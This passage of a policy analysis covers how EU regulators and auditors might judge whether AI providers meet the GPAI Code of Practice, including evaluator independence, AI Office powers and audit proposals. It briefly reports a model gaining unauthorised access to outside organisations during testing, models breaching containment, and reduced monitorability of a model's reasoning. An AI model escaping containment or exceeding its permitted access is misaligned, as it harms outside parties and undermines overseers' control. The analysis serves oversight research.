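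Cases like these are easy because everyone can see what the rule is for. Knowing the purpose helps much less when the dispute is about how much a provider has to do. Two auditors can agree that elicitation is meant to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities and still disagree about whether the provider should have tried a fifth scaffold.

Under Measure 10.1, a signatory that relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method must keep track of its justification for doing so and give it to the AI Office on request. An auditor with the same access could check whether the provider has a justification for each choice and whether it has given different reasons for the same method at different times.

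### External evaluators can contradict a provider but not overrule it

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires external evaluators who test a model alongside the provider to have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, since it could otherwise learn what the tests contain and train its next model to pass them.

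The evaluators must also be independent, but the Code does not specify when a paid contract makes them financially dependent. An evaluator that earns €400,000 of its €1 million annual income from one developer would probably have to dismiss staff if it lost that client. One auditor might call this dependence, while another might accept it because the contract guarantees the evaluator's freedom to reach its own conclusions.

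The July 2026 implementing regulation requires the European Commission to consider a wider range of connections when it appoints experts for official evaluations. It must take into account any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. These connections don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban could exclude many of the people who know most about testing these models, because much of their experience comes from working with the companies.

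#### When a provider can do without them

The Code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models. It also excuses a provider that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it finds. As an example of a search, it gives a public call open for 20 business days.

Suppose three teams answer such a call. The provider rejects one for weak security and another because nobody on it knows biology. It considers the third qualified, but they cannot agree on whether the team may publish its findings. The provider has failed to appoint anyone, so on a literal reading it can use the exception. On a purposive reading it probably cannot, because a qualified team was available.

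The Code does not specify how much extra uncertainty the provider must allow for when an evaluation is missing. The provider could raise its safety margin from 10% to 11% and say that it had taken the missing evaluation into account.

External evaluators also cannot decide which tier a model is in. If an outside team got 26% from the earlier hacking model, above the 20% threshold, the provider would have to report that result next to its own 12%, but the provider would still choose the tier. Its Framework must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead, apart from the results of external evaluations. The word "whether" suggests that a provider could answer that they do not.

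### What the AI Office can do

When the AI Office asks a provider for documents, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it needs and the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

After reading the documents or testing the model, the Office can ask the provider to change something. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of request:

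- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if the Office's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the Office thinks a misuse filter is inadequate, it therefore seems to need its own evaluation of the model before it can request a better filter. Otherwise it would have to seek a restriction or recall, or the Commission would have to start proceedings for a fine. This makes the Office's capacity to test models very important. "Serious and substantiated concern" is also open to interpretation, although it presumably requires less than proof that the filter is inadequate.

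The Commission can also make a provider's commitments binding. For example, if a provider offered to retrain its filter every month, the Commission could make that a legal duty. An auditor would then have a definite criterion for that provider, however "appropriate" is interpreted for others. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks such a commitment, if the information it gave was misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

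### The first requests and the possible investigations

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, says the Office was very cooperative before August. In the requests, the Office now assumes that providers have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

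OpenAI and Anthropic received more specific questions after the Hugging Face breach and after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

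According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the companies had to answer questions about every case in which their models breached containment. The questions also covered whether the breaches affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Independent experts on the scientific panel contributed some of the questions, so the Office isn't relying only on its own staff to judge what matters.

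Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December.

Even if the Commission opens these cases, they may not clarify what "appropriate" means. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such testing. A court that agreed would not need to decide whether the companies' containment was good enough. If the Commission wins on the exemption, it will have to explain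 what was wrong with the companies' risk assessment, and auditors would then have a first official example to apply.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. If three people needed 20 business days to test one model for one of the four specified risks, testing it for all four would take 240 person-days. Testing all 33 models that Epoch AI counted above the compute threshold would take 7,920 person-days. At 220 working days a year, that would take up the whole unit's time for a year, leaving none for reading Model Reports.

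Nobody expects the Office to test every model, and it can appoint outside experts. A regulator can also influence companies it never inspects if they think it might. But the Office will have to choose its cases, and most disputes between an auditor and a provider will probably never reach it.

Premise 5 therefore holds in law. The Commission can overrule a provider, and a company that defies it risks a fine. For cases the Commission never takes up, what matters is whether an auditor can predict how it would decide.

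### Where official guidance exists

Publishing interpretations of the Code would make it more predictable. Signatories recognise that they must interpret the Code in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office, so even legally non-binding guidance could settle many disputes.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, does this for Commitment 8. That commitment requires a provider to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it (managing it directly), supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The report interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, its place among related laws, and its purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities.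 An auditor could use the checklist almost immediately. It is less clear whether a research report like this counts as AI Office guidance that signatories must follow.

The AI Office is also working out who qualifies as an external evaluator. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, as well as criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, sets out the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. A published score could settle the earlier case of the evaluator that earns 40% of its income from one developer, and would make it harder for a provider to claim that it could not find anyone qualified.

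In January 2027 the Office plans to hold a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks how long evaluators should stay, which internal records they should see, and how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work. It also asks on what grounds a provider may redact or delay the evaluators' report. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the company, although it did not use it.

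The Code's signatories also hold some discussions in the Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce considered at its July meeting how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessments. Such meetings could help providers agree on best practice, but outsiders would need to know what the providers had agreed.

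For the disputes that matter most to a capability threshold, there seems to be no comparable guidance:

| Question | Official guidance by early December 2026 | What an auditor can use now |
|---|---|---|
| Which models do the duties cover? | Guidelines from July 2025 | A formula and worked examples |
| Who in the company is responsible for risk? | Report on Commitment 8 | A checklist |
| Who is qualified to test a model? | Workshop report | A proposed scoring system |
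| Where should a risk tier begin? | None comparable | The provider's Framework |
| How hard must testers try? | None comparable | The Code's minimum requirements and examples |
| When are safeguards good enough? | None comparable | The provider's acceptance criteria |

In November, the scientific panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and on each of the four specified risks. Guidance may therefore come, but the Commission has started with easier tasks, such as writing a checklist for assigning responsibilities, rather than deciding how much help a model may give a novice.

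Technical standards, including any European harmonised standard, could also fill some of the gaps. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the Code's provisions. A standard for elicitation could list the tools, token limits and stopping rules that an auditor should look for. But a standard that merely required "appropriate" elicitation would not settle anything.

### Whether vague duties become definite with use

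Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 50 km/h", from standards, which in this sense are open-ended duties such as "drive at a safe speed", not technical documents. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to choose the number, while a standard takes more work to apply, because someone has to decide whether 70 km/h was safe on that road in that weather. After enough decisions about fog, ice and school gates, drivers can predict the next one quite well.

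On this view, the meaning of "appropriate" will become clearer as the AI Office issues guidance, the Commission and the courts decide cases, and auditors learn from one another what to accept. If the Code had set fixed numbers when it appeared in 2025, it might have tied everyone to tests that are already out of date.

Financial audit is the best evidence for this argument. Auditors have to decide whether an error in a company's accounts is "material", meaning large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. A common starting point is about 5% of profit before tax, or €10 million for a company with a profit of €200 million. Auditors adjust the figure for the company's circumstances, so they don't always agree, but their starting figures rarely differ widely. This consistency developed through professional standards, training, inspections of auditors' work and lawsuits over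 failed audits.

These conditions are mostly missing for advanced AI. Thousands of companies publish audited accounts every year, whereas Epoch AI counted only twelve developers with models above the compute threshold. If each developer faced one dispute a year over elicitation, there would be 60 decisions in five years, on models that differ in their abilities and in how they were tested.

Models also change faster than disputes are decided. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and almost five months later the Commission was still assessing replies to its questions. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. A final decision, followed by an appeal, could easily concern models that nobody uses any more.

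Precedents about testing method should last much longer than precedents about specific numbers. If the Commission decided that a limit of 200,000 tokens was sufficient for a hacking test, the decision might be useless within a year. If it decided that a provider may not stop testing while the score is still clearly rising, an auditor could apply that rule to future models.

Secrecy is harder to work around. Full Model Reports and providers' justifications are not public, so an auditor cannot easily learn what the Office has accepted from other companies. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because details of a biological test or a weak safeguard could help an attacker. But the Office could publish its reasoning without those details. It could report, for example, that it rejected an assessment because the provider tested only one scaffold and could not explain why.

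Practice is also a poor way to settle how much risk is acceptable. Auditors can learn from experience which elicitation techniques reveal more of a model's ability, but testing cannot establish whether one attack in 25 years is tolerable. If companies converged on that figure, this would show only that they were willing to accept it, and most of the people at risk would have had no part in the decision.

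The case for waiting is therefore fairly good for elicitation and for the quality of arguments in a Model Report, but weak for where to set a tier and for the acceptance decision, which someone has to make openly.

### Ways to make disputes easier to settle

#### Grading how much an auditor has seen

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on information from the company and move from mainly assessing particular systems to examining the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

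The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline. It recommends level 2, which requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Audit conclusions at any level should state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This would help when a provider updates a model a week after the audit.

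This would make weak evidence much easier to spot. A reader could tell whether an auditor had only read the company's summary or had inspected its logs and interviewed its staff. But even at level 4, an auditor could know everything about a filter and still not know whether stopping 99.5% of harmful requests was "appropriate".

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the company's choices. This would avoid what happened in the first platform audits, when EY deferred to definitions written by Meta's management. But without coordination, two auditors could define different criteria and reach different verdicts on the same company. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could solve this, a non-profit body modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would give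 final approval to the body's standards, and the body could hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. It could also require all auditors to follow common rules, such as treating refusals in the same way or using the same rule for uncertain results.

#### Requiring an audit every year

Illinois's new law is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Annual audits would give auditors regular practice and produce more audit opinions than occasional investigations would.

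The value of these audits will depend on the criteria auditors apply. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will reward vague promises. To judge whether the framework is adequate as well, they will need a standard from outside it. The platform audits have shown that requiring an annual audit does not by itself create such a standard.

#### Listing the judgement calls

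Martino Lena thinks asking regulators for fixed safety standards is too optimistic and may be the wrong aim, because the technology moves fast. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where a provider must make a value judgement. The list would follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would record what they decided at each point and on what principle, but could still decide as they liked.

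Martino Lena's examples include OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as correct answers and its decision to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated Astra's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Lena also cites Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, a few days before its chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Each decision may be defensible, but under the current rules the companies largely determine which of their decisions to present as judgment calls.

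With such a list, the Office might find that nine of twelve providers count refusals as evidence of ability and three count them as failures. It could ask the three to explain their choice, and auditors would know what to ask every company. The comparison would not show who was right, since the three might have better reasons than the nine. It also would not reveal a lax choice that all twelve had made. The list is therefore most useful for preparing guidance, because the Office has to know how providers differ before it can sensibly choose a common rule.

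#### Thresholds set by the regulator

The most direct remedy is for the AI Office to set the threshold itself. For example, it could adopt the earlier laboratory-trial rule, which limits the gain in novices' success to 10 percentage points, as the default for biological tiers and review it every six months. Auditors would then start from the same figure at every company, though providers could use a different threshold if they justified it.

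A common threshold would also remove the advantage a company gains by writing vaguer tiers than its competitors. The compute threshold shows that EU law can work with a fixed figure, but also that such a figure can quickly become outdated.

A threshold set by the AI Office would apply to every provider, so if it were too lenient, they could all follow it and claim to be safe. If providers chose their own thresholds, some would probably be too lenient and others stricter than necessary. Providers could also train their models to score just below a published cut-off, so the Office would need to keep some test questions secret and change them regularly.

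Officials may also be reluctant to choose a figure because a default of 10 points implies that 9 points of extra help for a novice may be acceptable, and few public bodies would want to defend that after an attack. Providers already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a capable model, though they can describe the remaining risk as "low". If the AI Office set the figure, the European Parliament could at least question the Commission about it.
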